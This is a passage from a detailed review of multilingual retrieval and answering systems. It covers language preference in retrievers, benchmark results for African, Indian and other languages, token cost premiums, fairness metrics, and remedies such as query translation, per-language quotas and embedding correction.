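| Russian | 55.0 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 62.3 |

For all five languages, the English Wikipedia is the better source on the translated questions but the worse one on the speakers' own questions. A system that searched only in English would lose 5 to 14 points on the speakers' own questions. Local passages also make it easier to spell names as the reference answers do, but they have that advantage on MKQA too, where English was still the better source. The questions and their reference answers must therefore explain the reversal.

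The loss comes from leaving out the local edition. When Chirkova and colleagues searched all 13 Wikipedia editions together, each of the five languages scored at least as well as with its local edition alone. BGE-M3's preference for the language of the question probably helps, since it steers the search towards the local edition.

That same preference hurts people, including English speakers, who ask about a place in a language other than the local one. In the test by Amiraz and colleagues, systems often failed to retrieve the Arabic documents that answered English questions about Emirati law. A Korean speaker asking about Finnish history could have the same problem, though MKQA and XOR-TyDi contain few questions that would reveal it.

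### Ten African languages

None of the languages in these tables is among the worst supported. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu, with more than 18,000 claims to check. Checking a claim takes much the same steps as answering a question. A retriever finds a document, a second step picks out the relevant sentences, and a language model decides whether they support, refute or don't settle the claim.

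The claims about culture and news most resemble what people might really ask. Native speakers wrote them in their own language, using local news and Wikipedia articles on subjects such as food, politics and sport. A version of multilingual-E5 had the highest average score of any retriever in the African languages, 0.53 (nDCG for the first ten results), but it scored 0.74 in English. Among the African languages, it scored highest in Igbo, at 0.63, and about 0.45 in isiZulu and Twi.

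The claims differ by language, so some languages' sets may be harder than others. The ranking also depends on the retriever. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Amharic scored 0.56 and English 0.43.

The health claims allow a stricter comparison. Annotators wrote them in English from World Health Organization articles, and translators put both claims and articles into the ten languages. The best retriever scored 0.30 for English claims and 0.22 on average for claims in African languages. Missing text cannot explain this gap, because every document exists in every language.

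These low scores can overstate the harm to users because the team counted all 11 versions of an article as relevant. Suppose a retriever puts the Swahili article first for a Swahili claim and finds none of the other versions. Its DCG is 1, and the best possible DCG, with relevant documents in all ten places, is 4.54. The score is 1/4.54, or 0.22, even though the user has the right article. Missing documents in other languages does harm only when the needed text exists in just one of them, which never happens in this part of the test but often happens outside it.

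Azime and colleagues then gave the retrievers the right document and had them find the sentences relevant to the claim. AfriE5, a model adapted to African languages, scored 0.74 on the English health documents and an average of 0.41 on the African-language ones. No text was missing, and there were no English passages to rank above the African-language ones, so neither a shortage of documents nor language preference can explain this gap.

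Some of the health gap is likely due to translation rather than poor models. The score of BM25, which only matches words, fell just as steeply, from 0.78 to 0.38. Annotators wrote the English claims with the article in front of them and could reuse its wording, and translating claims and articles separately probably broke many of those matches. Where speakers wrote the claims from articles in their own language, BM25 averaged 0.54 in the African languages and reached 0.80 in Shona, above its English score of 0.75.

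In the last step, several open models did little better than guessing among the three labels. One of them, AfriqueQwen-14B, got only about 33% right even in English, so language wasn't the problem. After the team trained it on a small set of examples and supplied the evidence, its accuracy on health claims was 65.2% in English, 65.6% in Swahili and 63.7% in Amharic, but 46.9% in Wolof and 45.2% in Twi. Even if the search were perfect, Wolof and Twi speakers would still have a model that often misjudges the evidence.

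Azime and colleagues tested each of the three steps separately and found that all of them can fail in African languages. Their results don't show how much each step contributes to a wrong final verdict.

### Indian languages and real users

*IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, without search, on more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages, including Nepali, Odia, Bodo and Santali. Gemini 2.5 had the highest average score, 58%, followed by GPT-5 with 45%. The questions test knowledge and grammar, so a model might do better when it can read the answer in a passage. But when a search in one of these languages fails, the model has little knowledge of its own to use instead.

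*IndicRAGSuite* (Prasanjith, More and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of the whole process of searching and answering in 13 Indian languages. The test uses human translations of 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of English search queries. Like MKQA, it therefore measures how well Indian users could get answers to other people's questions.

Real users also type differently from the text in many benchmarks. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a chatbot in India that screens for respiratory illness. Its users spoke mainly Hindi but often typed it in Latin letters and mixed it with English, even when the interface was in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. A retriever that handles standard written Hindi well may do worse with such messages, and a benchmark of careful translations would not show the difference.

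Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, encountered the same mixing of languages in India, in messages that were often short and left out important symptoms. Their chatbot retrieves passages from selected medical guidelines and sends high-risk cases to answers that experts prepared. They evaluated it partly on 781 real queries, using criteria they designed with clinicians. Because it searches only vetted guidelines, irrelevant English web pages can't displace useful passages, but a mismatch between the mother's language and the guideline's can still cause errors.

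Some systems avoid the problem by excluding the local language. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a retrieval system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a tablet. The system and its documents are only in English, although the people it serves work in Swahili. Its developers consider it essential to test the system in Swahili and study it with the midwives before anyone uses it on patients.

Good answers may not be enough to win users either. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an Indian civil society organisation says its health chatbot failed to catch on because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web.

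### Election questions in Spanish

The clearest evidence that current products give worse answers in some languages concerns Spanish, a high-resource language. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models with web search 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, for a total of 900 questions in English and 900 in Spanish. Seven analysts compared the answers with official information.

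In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. With 900 answers per language, a 16-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones. More often than being outdated or wrong, a Spanish answer had the main fact right but left out something like a deadline or a required step, which could keep the person from voting.

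The choice of model mattered as much as the language. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of questions in English and 82% in Spanish, and its Spanish score was higher than the English scores of four of the other models. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% in English to 38% in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once. They also chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, which makes the test harder than usual.

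The scores don't show where the Spanish answers went wrong. The models may have found poorer pages, searched less, or found the same pages and summarised them less fully. There is more official information about US voting in English, so searching in English could be the best way to help a Spanish speaker who asks about a deadline in Ohio.

Spanish speakers had a similar problem. In a 2024 test by the news organisations Proof News and Factchequeado, more than half of the Spanish answers about the US election contained errors, compared with 43% of the English ones (Fortune, 2024). According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, the models often gave very different answers to the same question in the two languages, and often both were wrong.

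Chatbots don't always do worse in other languages than in English. The Social Science Research Council summarises an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots failed on 43% of news questions in English, 34% in French and 39% in Italian. The failure rate was 55% in Russian and 51% in Chinese, which NewsGuard attributes to low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages. For people who ask in Russian or Chinese, a system that favours sources in the language of the question could do more harm than one that favours English sources.

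Someone who switches from Nepali to imperfect English may still get a worse answer than a fluent English speaker. Leading models give less accurate answers to people whose English is weaker, according to MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026).

### Readers who can't check and writers who lose readers

A correct answer is less useful if the reader can't verify it. In the mental health audit by Nguyen and colleagues, only about a quarter of the sources cited for Nepali questions suited the language. That share changed by less than 2 points when the researchers left out parts of the data. ChatGPT gave Twi speakers few sources in any language.

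The audit doesn't show how many people this harms. Many Nepali speakers read English, and some may prefer an American hospital's page to a local one. The loss falls on those who don't read English, who are also the least able to notice if the answer misrepresents its source. Researchers could test this by giving people an answer with one deliberate error and sources in either Nepali or English, then counting how many find the error.

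People who write in smaller languages also lose exposure if their pages don't appear. Kerche and colleagues found that domestic news outlets made up a smaller share of the sources Latin American users got from AI models than from search engines. But a smaller share of citations doesn't translate directly into lost visits or income, since many users never click on a source.

Wikipedia's small editions could suffer more lasting damage. They depend on readers who become editors, and unchecked machine translation already fills some of them. If AI systems answer Yoruba questions from English articles, fewer people may visit the Yoruba edition and correct it, which would leave even less good Yoruba text to retrieve. This is plausible, but the retrieval experiments don't test it.

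### Paying by the token

Companies that offer language models to developers usually charge by the token. Since the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, it also costs more, takes longer to generate and uses up more of the model's input limit. The usual measure is

premium = tokens for a text in one language / tokens for the same text in English

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) calculated it in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* from 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table shows some of the 25 language and script combinations they tested. Sarvam AI is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

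| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Marathi | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Tamil | 7.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Punjabi | 7.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer removed most of the extra tokens needed for Hindi and Bengali but slightly increased the number needed for Santali written in the Ol Chiki script. Sarvam's figures show that large numbers of extra tokens result from tokenizer design rather than from the languages themselves.

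Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of a hypothetical customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month with GPT-4o. At November 2026 prices, it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. The choice of model affects the cost even more than the language does. Sarvam's largest model would handle the Odia chats for about 5,000 rupees, although this comparison ignores the quality of the answers.

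People who type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English avoid much of the extra cost. With GPT-4o, the premium for social media posts written this way was 1.3.

Running an open model to save money can bring back the old token premiums. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A school that runs one of these models on its own computers pays no fee per token, but answers in Bengali are slower and less Bengali text fits in the context window.

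*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measures the premium for African and American languages using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in hundreds of languages. With OpenAI's newer tokenizer, the premium was 6.8 for Amharic, 3.1 for Yoruba, 2.1 for Guarani, 1.6 for Quechua and 1.4 for Swahili. Yoruba uses Latin letters, so script alone doesn't determine the premium. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, and the paper also presents that company's work.

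*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covers more African languages but compares tokens per word, which is a misleading measure of cost. Zulu expresses in one long word what takes several words in English or Hausa, so a Zulu text has fewer words. Somide puts the premium at 2.3 for Zulu and 1.4 for Hausa. Câmara compared whole texts using the same tokenizer and found 1.6 for Zulu and 2.2 for Hausa, which reverses the order.

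Somide also warns that retrieval systems have less room for passages in languages with high token premiums. This matters little in the basic design, where five 100-word passages in Amharic take about 4,500 tokens at Somide's rate of 9 per word, and many models accept 128,000. It matters more for agents that read dozens of long documents.

The people who pay the most for tokens don't always have the lowest answer scores. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) compares 124 languages with English on translated news texts. The median language needs 1.7 to 2.2 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Chinese, which scored lowest in the tests by Park and colleagues, needs only 0.95 to 1.4 times as many.

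Retrieving English passages can make an answer in another language cheaper. Suppose a task in English takes 20 tokens for the question, 700 for the passages and 50 for the answer, and an output token costs four times as much as an input token, as with GPT-4o. If one unit is the price of an input token, the task costs 720 + 4×50, or 920 units. Odia takes five times as many tokens, so the same task entirely in Odia costs 4,600. With the question and answer in Odia but the passages in English, it costs 100 + 700 + 4×250, or 1,800, about twice the English price. The Odia speaker, or whoever runs the service, saves money because the sources are in English, but a reader who knows only Odia can't check them.

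## Should a retriever treat all languages alike?

A retriever should mostly ignore language when passages contain different information, because any language preference can hide the passage that answers the question. When passages contain the same information, the version in the reader's language is usually more useful. Researchers measure these two goals separately, and a retriever that does well on one can do badly on the other.

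### Four standards and three cases

Studies of language preference judge retrievers by four standards, often without stating them:

- rank passages by content alone;
- prefer the reader's own language when the content is equal;
- give each language a fair share of the places;
- choose whatever yields the best answer.

The table applies them to two choices for someone who reads Swahili, and to a disputed border that sources in two languages describe differently.

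| Standard | Equivalent Swahili and English passages | Better English passage, weaker Swahili one | Disputed border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone | Either order | English first | Either order, if both are equally relevant |
| Own language when content is equal | Swahili first | English first | No guidance, because the content differs |
| Fair share | A place for each | A place for each | A place for each side's language |
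| Best answer | Whichever the answering model uses better | Usually English | No guidance without an agreed answer |

When the system keeps only five passages, giving each language a fair share can leave out useful ones. Two of the five places could go to passages that state the same facts, or a weak Swahili passage might displace a better one. What counts as fair also depends on whether each language's share should be equal, match its proportion of the collection, or match its proportion of the useful passages.

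Wang and colleagues argue for the best-answer standard, under which the answering model should receive the most informative set of passages, whatever their languages. They judge a passage by the answers that four models write from it, so the result depends on the models. In the XQuAD answering test, a model did better with passages in the question's language. For a Swahili question, that would favour the Swahili version of two equivalent passages. But XQuAD has no Swahili, and a model that reads Swahili badly might do better with the English version. The standard also leaves out whether the reader can check the source.

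### Choosing between translations

Jang and colleagues designed their MLAIRE benchmark to test what retrievers do with equivalent passages. It uses three collections:

- Belebele, with 488 passages in 122 language versions;
- XQuAD, in 12 languages;
- MLQA, which covers seven languages but has at most four versions of each passage.

They tested 33 retrievers. Of these, 27 compare one embedding per text, three match words or weighted word pieces, and three compare texts token by token. For each question q, they found d*, the version of the right passage that the retriever scored highest. The Language Preference Rate (LPR) is the share of questions for which that version is in the question's language:

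LPR = (1 / |Q|) Σ 1[language of d* = language of q]

Here |Q| is the number of questions, and the bracket equals 1 if the languages match and 0 if they don't. LPR compares only the versions of the right passage with each other, so a retriever could score 100% while ranking irrelevant passages above every version.

For this reason, Jang and colleagues also sorted each retriever's first result into four groups, by whether it was the right passage and whether it was in the question's language. The table shows five retrievers on XQuAD and combines the two groups in which the first result was in another language. The last column, calculated from the published recall figures, is the share of the other 11 versions that appeared in the first 20 results.

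| Retriever | nDCG | LPR | First result: right passage, question's language | First result: wrong passage, question's language | First result: another language | Other versions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual-E5 (large) | 69.9 | 99.9% | 93.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% | 70% |
| BM25 | 23.3 | 98.8% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Embed (1B) | 94.6 | 84.1% | 82.3% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 95% |
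| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4% | 60.5% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 88% |
| LaBSE | 64.7 | 24.0% | 18.1% | 4.1% | 77.8% | 63% |

Even LaBSE, an older model trained to match translations, favours the question's language. All 33 retrievers had an LPR well above the 8.3% expected by chance with 12 versions.

Retrievers with a higher LPR tended to have a lower nDCG, the usual measure of retrieval quality. The correlation was −0.42 on MLQA, −0.40 on XQuAD and −0.32 on Belebele, though the last could be due to chance. Several of the 33 retrievers belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 33 independent data points.

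Part of this negative correlation arises because nDCG counts every language version of the right passage as relevant, as in the test with African health claims. A retriever that put the version in the question's language first and found no others would score 19.6 out of 100 on XQuAD, close to BM25's 23.3. Multilingual-E5 had a lower nDCG than BGE-M3, but it put the right passage in the question's language first more often than any other retriever in the test.

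### When a useful preference hides evidence

A preference for the question's language helps when every passage exists in that language but hurts when the answer exists only in another, as in Amiraz and colleagues' searches of Emirati laws. Multilingual-E5 missed 30% of the other-language versions on XQuAD, and BM25 missed 94%.

A retriever can also get a high LPR by matching the question's language without matching its content. On Belebele, BM25 had the highest LPR (89.8%), but for 43.7% of questions its first result was an irrelevant passage in the question's language. Jang and colleagues call such a preference "spurious" and suggest always reading LPR alongside the four groups.

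A retriever can prefer the reader's language without missing evidence in others. Llama-Nemotron-Embed favoured the question's language for 84.1% of XQuAD questions and still found 95% of the other versions. It did much worse with Belebele's 122 languages, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B had the best nDCG on that benchmark (74.4) and a fairly high LPR (73.2%). A retriever needs a preference strong enough to decide between translations but too weak to rank an irrelevant Swahili passage above a relevant English one.

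Average LPR can hide large differences between languages. On XQuAD, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the version in the question's language first for 98.0% of Romanian questions but only 53.3% of English ones. When retrievers ranked another language first, it was often from the same family or region. A Swahili question could therefore return a passage in another African language, which may be no easier for the reader than English.

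Jang and colleagues also adapted nDCG to reward passages in the reader's language. The right passage counts as 7 points in the question's language and 3 in any other, before the usual reduction for lower ranks. If a Swahili and an English version are the only relevant passages, the score is 1 with Swahili first and 0.83 with English first. But with 12 versions, moving the Swahili one from first place to twelfth lowers the score only to 0.85, even though the reader may have to scroll past 11 passages they can't read. The researchers did not test the 7-to-3 ratio with users. They also have no grade for a partly useful passage, so the measure offers no way to decide how much better an English passage must be to rank above a weaker Swahili one.

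### Do equally relevant passages get equal ranks?

Real collections rarely contain the same passage in every language. *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval* (Yang, Jänich and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced PEER (Probability of Equal Expected Rank) to compare different passages that people had judged equally relevant. Wang and colleagues later adapted the measure for rerankers.

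For each question, it groups these passages by language and applies the Kruskal–Wallis test to their ranks:

H = (N − 1) × Σ nⱼ (r̄ⱼ − r̄)² / Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The top sum is over languages, where nⱼ is the number of relevant passages in language j and r̄ⱼ is their average rank. The bottom sum is over all N relevant passages, where rᵢ is the rank of passage i and r̄ is their average rank. A larger H means a larger difference between languages and a lower p-value. PEER is the average p-value.

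If three Swahili passages rank 1, 2 and 3, and three equally relevant English ones rank 4, 5 and 6, H is 3.86 and the p-value is 0.05. If the two languages alternate instead, H is 0.43 and the p-value is 0.51. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if language had no effect on the ranking. Yang and colleagues describe it more loosely as the probability that the ranking is fair.

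The measure can also include irrelevant passages, weighted according to the user. An analyst who wants each country's perspective loses little if the irrelevant results are mostly in Russian. Someone looking for a single answer might start to ignore all Russian results, so the measure should count irrelevant passages for that person.

PEER can't detect a preference for one language when each language has only one relevant passage, because the two sums in its formula are then equal regardless of the order of the passages. With one Swahili and one English passage, PEER is 0.32 whichever comes first. On XQuAD it would be about 0.44 for every retriever, including one that always ranked English first. Because PEER averages p-values, a small bias repeated in thousands of questions also doesn't add up to strong evidence, but it would in a test that pooled the questions.

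Yang and colleagues tested PEER on European news in English, French, German and Spanish, using English questions. A retriever trained only on English scored 0.22 for the first 20 results, and a version trained on the collection's languages scored 0.32. On a collection in Chinese, Persian and Russian, the English-trained version scored slightly higher (0.46 to 0.43), perhaps because the collection had no English documents for it to favour.

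The paper compared PEER with AWRF (Attention Weighted Ranked Fairness), which follows the fair-share standard by comparing each language's exposure with a target, here its share of the relevant documents. Over the first 1,000 results, AWRF correlated with recall at 0.93. A system that finds nearly all the relevant documents automatically gives each language close to its target share, so AWRF mostly measured how much the system had found.

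### Comparing questions instead of passages

Later research has also tested whether people get the same results when they ask a question in different languages. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* introduces MRC, the average rank correlation between the results for different translations of a question. Identical rankings score 100 and unrelated ones about 0. On European Parliament speeches, with questions in 24 languages, BM25 scored 0.6 for the first five results and two embedding-based retrievers scored 11.7 and 13.1.

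MRC conflicts with the own-language standard. A retriever would lose points for ranking the Swahili version first for Swahili speakers and the English version first for English speakers, but could score 100 by always putting English first. *MIMO* (2026) reports more consistent MRC results across 14 languages, but this does not show that its model treats passages in those languages equally.

Max@R, from *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026), follows the content-alone standard more closely. It measures how far down the ranking one must go to find every equivalent version of a passage. If the English version is first and the Swahili one is 40th, Max@R is 40, and it stays at 40 if they swap places. A good score requires ranking every translation near the top. That is a sensible test of a retriever's understanding, but if only five passages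 can be used, translations of the same passage take places that could hold other information.

### A disputed border

Measures based on relevance help least when sources disagree. Spanish and Arabic passages about Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa that Morocco claims, may be equally relevant but support different answers. A system that favours the language of the question then creates what Sharma and colleagues call "linguistic information cocoons".

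*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether searching in more languages helps by asking models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. The models received no passages, Wikipedia passages in the question's language, or passages from a pool that also included English and the other claimants' languages.

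Command-R gave the same answer in different languages 64.2% of the time without passages, 74.3% with passages in the question's language and 78.7% with the multilingual pool of passages. For GPT-4o-mini, passages in the question's language lowered consistency from 78.6% to 71.7%. The multilingual pool also did more than single-language passages to reduce the tendency to name a different country depending on the question's language.

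These results support searching the languages of all sides in a dispute, but not necessarily retrieving equal numbers of passages from each. Li and colleagues took the ten best passages from the pool without quotas, and the retriever still favoured the question's language. A model that answers "Spain" in every language is also perfectly consistent, but not necessarily fair. The models had to choose one country, although a good answer about Ceuta would explain both claims.

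### What do searchers prefer?

Jang and colleagues cite earlier research, not a user study of their own, as evidence that people prefer results in the language of their query, but the findings are mixed. The 32 usable participants in *An empirical analysis of user behaviour on multilingual information retrieval* preferred to search in their own language. But *How do multilingual users search?* (Steichen and Lowe, 2020) found in five large studies that people chose mixed-language lists almost as often as lists in their main language alone. Participants found their main language more comfortable but said results in their second language were often more relevant and trustworthy.

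How a system displays the languages also matters. In *Supporting the Modern Polyglot* (Steichen and Freund, 2015), 885 multilingual people compared five layouts for search results. The most popular layout gave each language its own panel on the same page, and the least popular was a single list that alternated between languages, which is similar to what a language-blind retriever might return. The study estimates that people would choose the panels over the alternating list 74% of the time. Many participants picked a result outside their main language as the most interesting. The task used prepared searches and took about six minutes, so people may choose differently when they need the information themselves.

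People may also stay in one language out of habit. In *Language Scent*, Zhu, Reinecke and Mitra (2026) interviewed ten Chinese speakers fluent in English. The interviewees knew that the two languages offered different information, but often avoided switching because they had to translate and repeat the search. One always asked in Chinese first, which often failed. In a second study, 16 people used a search system that showed both languages together, which helped them gather more varied information. Clicks on results in the user's own language are therefore weak evidence that the user wanted only those results.

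*User Model-Based Intent-Aware Metrics for Multilingual Search Evaluation* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about web search. A model of user behaviour made better predictions when it assumed that a document in one language could satisfy someone who wanted another. Google also warns users that results may not be in the language of their search, especially in places where many people speak more than one language.

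Most of this research deliberately recruited people who read at least two languages. Someone who reads only Swahili needs results in Swahili, and these studies can't show how much relevance that person would give up to get them.

### When a model reads the sources

The evidence on searchers applies less directly when a model reads the passages and writes the answer. If the model can turn an English passage into a correct Swahili answer, the user doesn't need to understand English. Ordinary search is moving in this direction too, as Google sometimes translates the titles and snippets of foreign-language results.

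The reader's language still matters for checking the answer. A passage's language can also affect accuracy, but that depends on which languages the model handles best, which surveys of human searchers don't measure. A system could therefore search for evidence by content alone, then cite a Swahili passage for a Swahili-speaking reader wherever Swahili and English passages support the same statement.

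## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The remedies that need the fewest resources correct the search, and they help most when a retriever strongly favours the language of the question, as multilingual-E5 does. They help little with BGE-M3, which most of these studies use. Changing the question before the search gives the largest reported improvements in answers, but part of that improvement may come from scoring answers in a different language.

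### Translating the question

English pivoting means translating a question into English before searching. Park and colleagues had Qwen3-235B translate each question, then used the translation to search the English and local editions of Wikipedia. They also tested their own method, DELTA, which searches with the English and original versions of the question together. The table shows the character 3-gram recall of Qwen3-235B's answers.

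| Question language | Original question | English pivoting | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | | 63.9 |
| German | 63.8 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Spanish | 63.8 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| Arabic | 47.8 | 55.1 | 62.6 |
| Japanese | 46.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| Thai | 40.7 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Korean | 40.1 | 54.6 | 63.3 |
| Chinese | 37.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 |

The average score over the seven languages other than English rises from 48.6 to 58.8 with pivoting and to 62.7 with DELTA. (The published DELTA average of 62.9 includes English.) Pivoting lowers scores on German and Spanish questions by 2 or 3 points, and DELTA lowers scores on English questions by 6.

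DELTA builds its search query in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into English.
2. A language model suggests Wikipedia titles and alternative names in both languages, and adds a short hint about the place.
3. A classifier judges whether the question is about a particular culture, and how sure it is.
4. A program joins all these pieces into one query and repeats the ones that should count for more.

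For example, the classifier gave a 93% probability that a Korean question about when South Korea last had the Olympics was culture-specific, so the query contained the Korean question three times and the English one once. DELTA retrieved a passage about Games held in South Korea, and the model correctly answered 2018. With pivoting, the top passage was about South Korean teams at the Olympics, and the model answered 1988. But the extra weight on Korean names can also misdirect the search, and it helped produce the answer Syngman Rhee to the question about the president during the Korean War.

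The classifier also had an advantage because it was given the original English version of each question from MKQA, which a system in practice wouldn't have if a user typed the question in Korean.

### Did the answers change language?

DELTA's scores are so similar across the eight languages that it is hard to believe they are for answers in those languages. They lie within 1.5 points of each other, while the same model's scores span more than 32 points when it searches with the original questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, DELTA's scores lie within 1.2 points of each other. Improving search shouldn't remove differences that come from the spelling of names and the length of the reference answers.

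Such even scores would be easy to explain if the model answered every question in English and the team used English references. The paper is inconsistent about the answer language. In the printed prompt, the program fills in the language the model should reply in, but according to the text introducing it, the prompt enforces concise English outputs. Both printed examples have Korean answers and references.

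Another test in the paper supports the English explanation. With the retrieved passages held fixed, adding all of DELTA's cues to the question gave a score of 72.9 for Korean, higher than the 71.2 that Command-R-35B scored on English questions with gold passages.

The gains in answer score from pivoting also don't track the gains in search. Arabic gained 10.2 points in recall of gold pages and 7.4 in answer score, while Thai gained less than 6 in recall and 19.7 in answer score. German recall rose by 4.8 points, but its answers got worse. Park and colleagues note that DELTA helps most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Switching to English references would also raise scores most in these languages, because the measure penalises respelled names, as Chirkova and colleagues found.

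If the remedies were the only methods scored in English, much of the 14-point gain for Korean could come from the change in scoring language. Korean speakers would also still need the answers translated. Researchers could find out how much of the gain is real by having bilingual people grade the Korean answers from all three methods.

The search results are cleaner evidence, though also incomplete. Park and colleagues compared DELTA with pivoting on 16,828 searches in seven languages for which a gold page existed. In 1,235 of them (7.3%), DELTA found a gold page that pivoting missed. The paper doesn't report how often the reverse happened, so the net gain is unknown.

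Pivoting can hurt people who ask about local matters, even if it improves average results. An English query is likely to favour English passages, which were the worse source for questions that Korean, Finnish and Arabic speakers wrote themselves.

### Reserving places for each language

Another remedy reserves places in the search results for each language, without changing the question. In a test with UAE government websites, Amiraz and colleagues retrieved ten Arabic and ten English passages instead of the best 20 overall. The share of questions with the answer in the first 20 results rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with BGE-M3 and by about 20 points with multilingual-E5. Results were not significantly worse for questions in the same language as the document.

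They measured only the search, but their other results allow an estimate of the effect on answers. In the legal test with BGE-M3, when the search found a passage with the answer, the reranker kept one 89% of the time, and the model then answered correctly 79% of the time. Together, these rates give 70% accuracy when the search succeeds, compared with about 10% when it fails. Each extra point of successful search should therefore add about 0.6 points of accuracy. The figure is almost the same for multilingual-E5, so its 20-point gain in search would add about 12 points of accuracy, and BGE-M3's gain would add 2 or 3. This assumes that the reranker treats the newly retrieved passages like the others, which a reranker with its own language preference might not.

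Equal quotas are much less attractive with 13 languages. If 50 places are divided among them, 11 languages get four passages each and the other two get three each. The table compares this split with the average results that BGE-M3 returned for Korean questions.

| Passage language | Places now | Places with equal quotas |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.5 | 3 or 4 |
| Korean | 8.7 | 3 or 4 |
| Japanese | 5.2 | 3 or 4 |
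| Finnish | 1.0 | 3 or 4 |
| Thai | 0.8 | 3 or 4 |

The quota will exclude an answer in the sixth-best English passage, which the ordinary search will usually retrieve. English questions would lose even more, since they now get about 22 English passages. In the UAE test, half the answers were in Arabic and half in English, and a passage needed only to be among the ten best in its language. On Wikipedia, where far more of the known answers are in English, the same rule could easily lower recall.

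Quotas also do not change the last step, which sends only five passages to the answering model and so leaves out at least eight of the 13 languages.

Guaranteeing each language a minimum number of places would do less damage. Two places for each of the 13 languages would use 26 of the 50 and leave 24 for the highest-scoring remaining passages. A system could also limit quotas to English, the language of the question, and the language of the location the question concerns. Amiraz and colleagues tested neither option, and they describe collections with more than two languages or uneven amounts of text per language as an open problem.

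### Subtracting the language from an embedding

Quotas work around the language signal in embeddings, whereas SHIFT, a method by Jang and colleagues, tries to remove it. They took about 533,000 passages and their machine translations, embedded both, and calculated the average difference:

V = (1/N) Σ (embedding of the translation − embedding of the original)

The system then subtracts αV from the embedding of every passage in the translation's language, where α is a number between 0 and 1. This moves those embeddings closer to those of texts in the question's language.

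In the earlier three-number example, a Korean question had the embedding (6, 2, 3) and an English passage with the answer had (6, 2, −3). Suppose the embeddings of English texts differ from those of their Korean versions by (0, 0, −6) on average. Subtracting this difference from the English passage's embedding gives (6, 2, 3), the same as the question's. Subtracting half of it gives (6, 2, 0), which has a similarity of 0.90 to the question, still well above the 0.67 of the Korean passage about ice cream.

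The table shows results on Belebele in 14 languages. Each cell gives the share of correct passages not in the query's language that appeared in the first 20 results, before and after the correction.

| Retriever | English queries | Chinese queries | Vietnamese queries | Hindi queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual-E5 (large) | 80% → 90% | 20% → 80% | 55% → 85% | 48% → 79% |
| BGE-M3 | 86% → 87% | 81% → 82% | 83% → 83% | 76% → 77% |
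| Llama-Nemotron-Embed (1B) | 67% → 68% | 57% → 65% | 42% → 58% | 61% → 66% |
| GTE-Qwen2 (1.5B) | 89% → 91% | 87% → 88% | 63% → 84% | 47% → 61% |

SHIFT helps most where the preference for the query's language was strongest. Jang and colleagues chose the best α for each model on the same benchmarks they used for the results, which slightly overstates the method's benefit. But every value of α they tried improved the average score.

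The gains were smaller in a more realistic collection of Chinese and Russian documents, searched with English queries. Multilingual-E5's nDCG rose from 0.409 to 0.448, and BGE-M3's fell from 0.472 to 0.470. This collection contained no English documents to crowd out the others, so the correction had less to fix.

SHIFT needs a new V for each question language, which would be awkward for a service with users in many languages. However, moving all passages towards English raised multilingual-E5's average nDCG from 0.521 to 0.695 on queries in several languages, and moving the queries as well added almost nothing.

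The translations that Jang and colleagues used cover 14 languages, including Hindi and Indonesian but not Korean, Thai or any African language. However, the calculation doesn't require matching pairs, because the average difference between paired embeddings equals the difference between the two languages' average embeddings. Two collections on similar subjects, such as Korean and English news from the same weeks, might be enough to add a missing language, but the researchers did not try this.

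### Editing features instead

*LANGSAE EDITING* removes language features with a sparse autoencoder, a more complicated method with less predictable results. With multilingual-E5, it raised average recall on XQuAD from 78.1% to 91.5%. On Belebele, recall rose by about 20 points for Arabic questions and 22 for Japanese, but only 2 for English and Russian.

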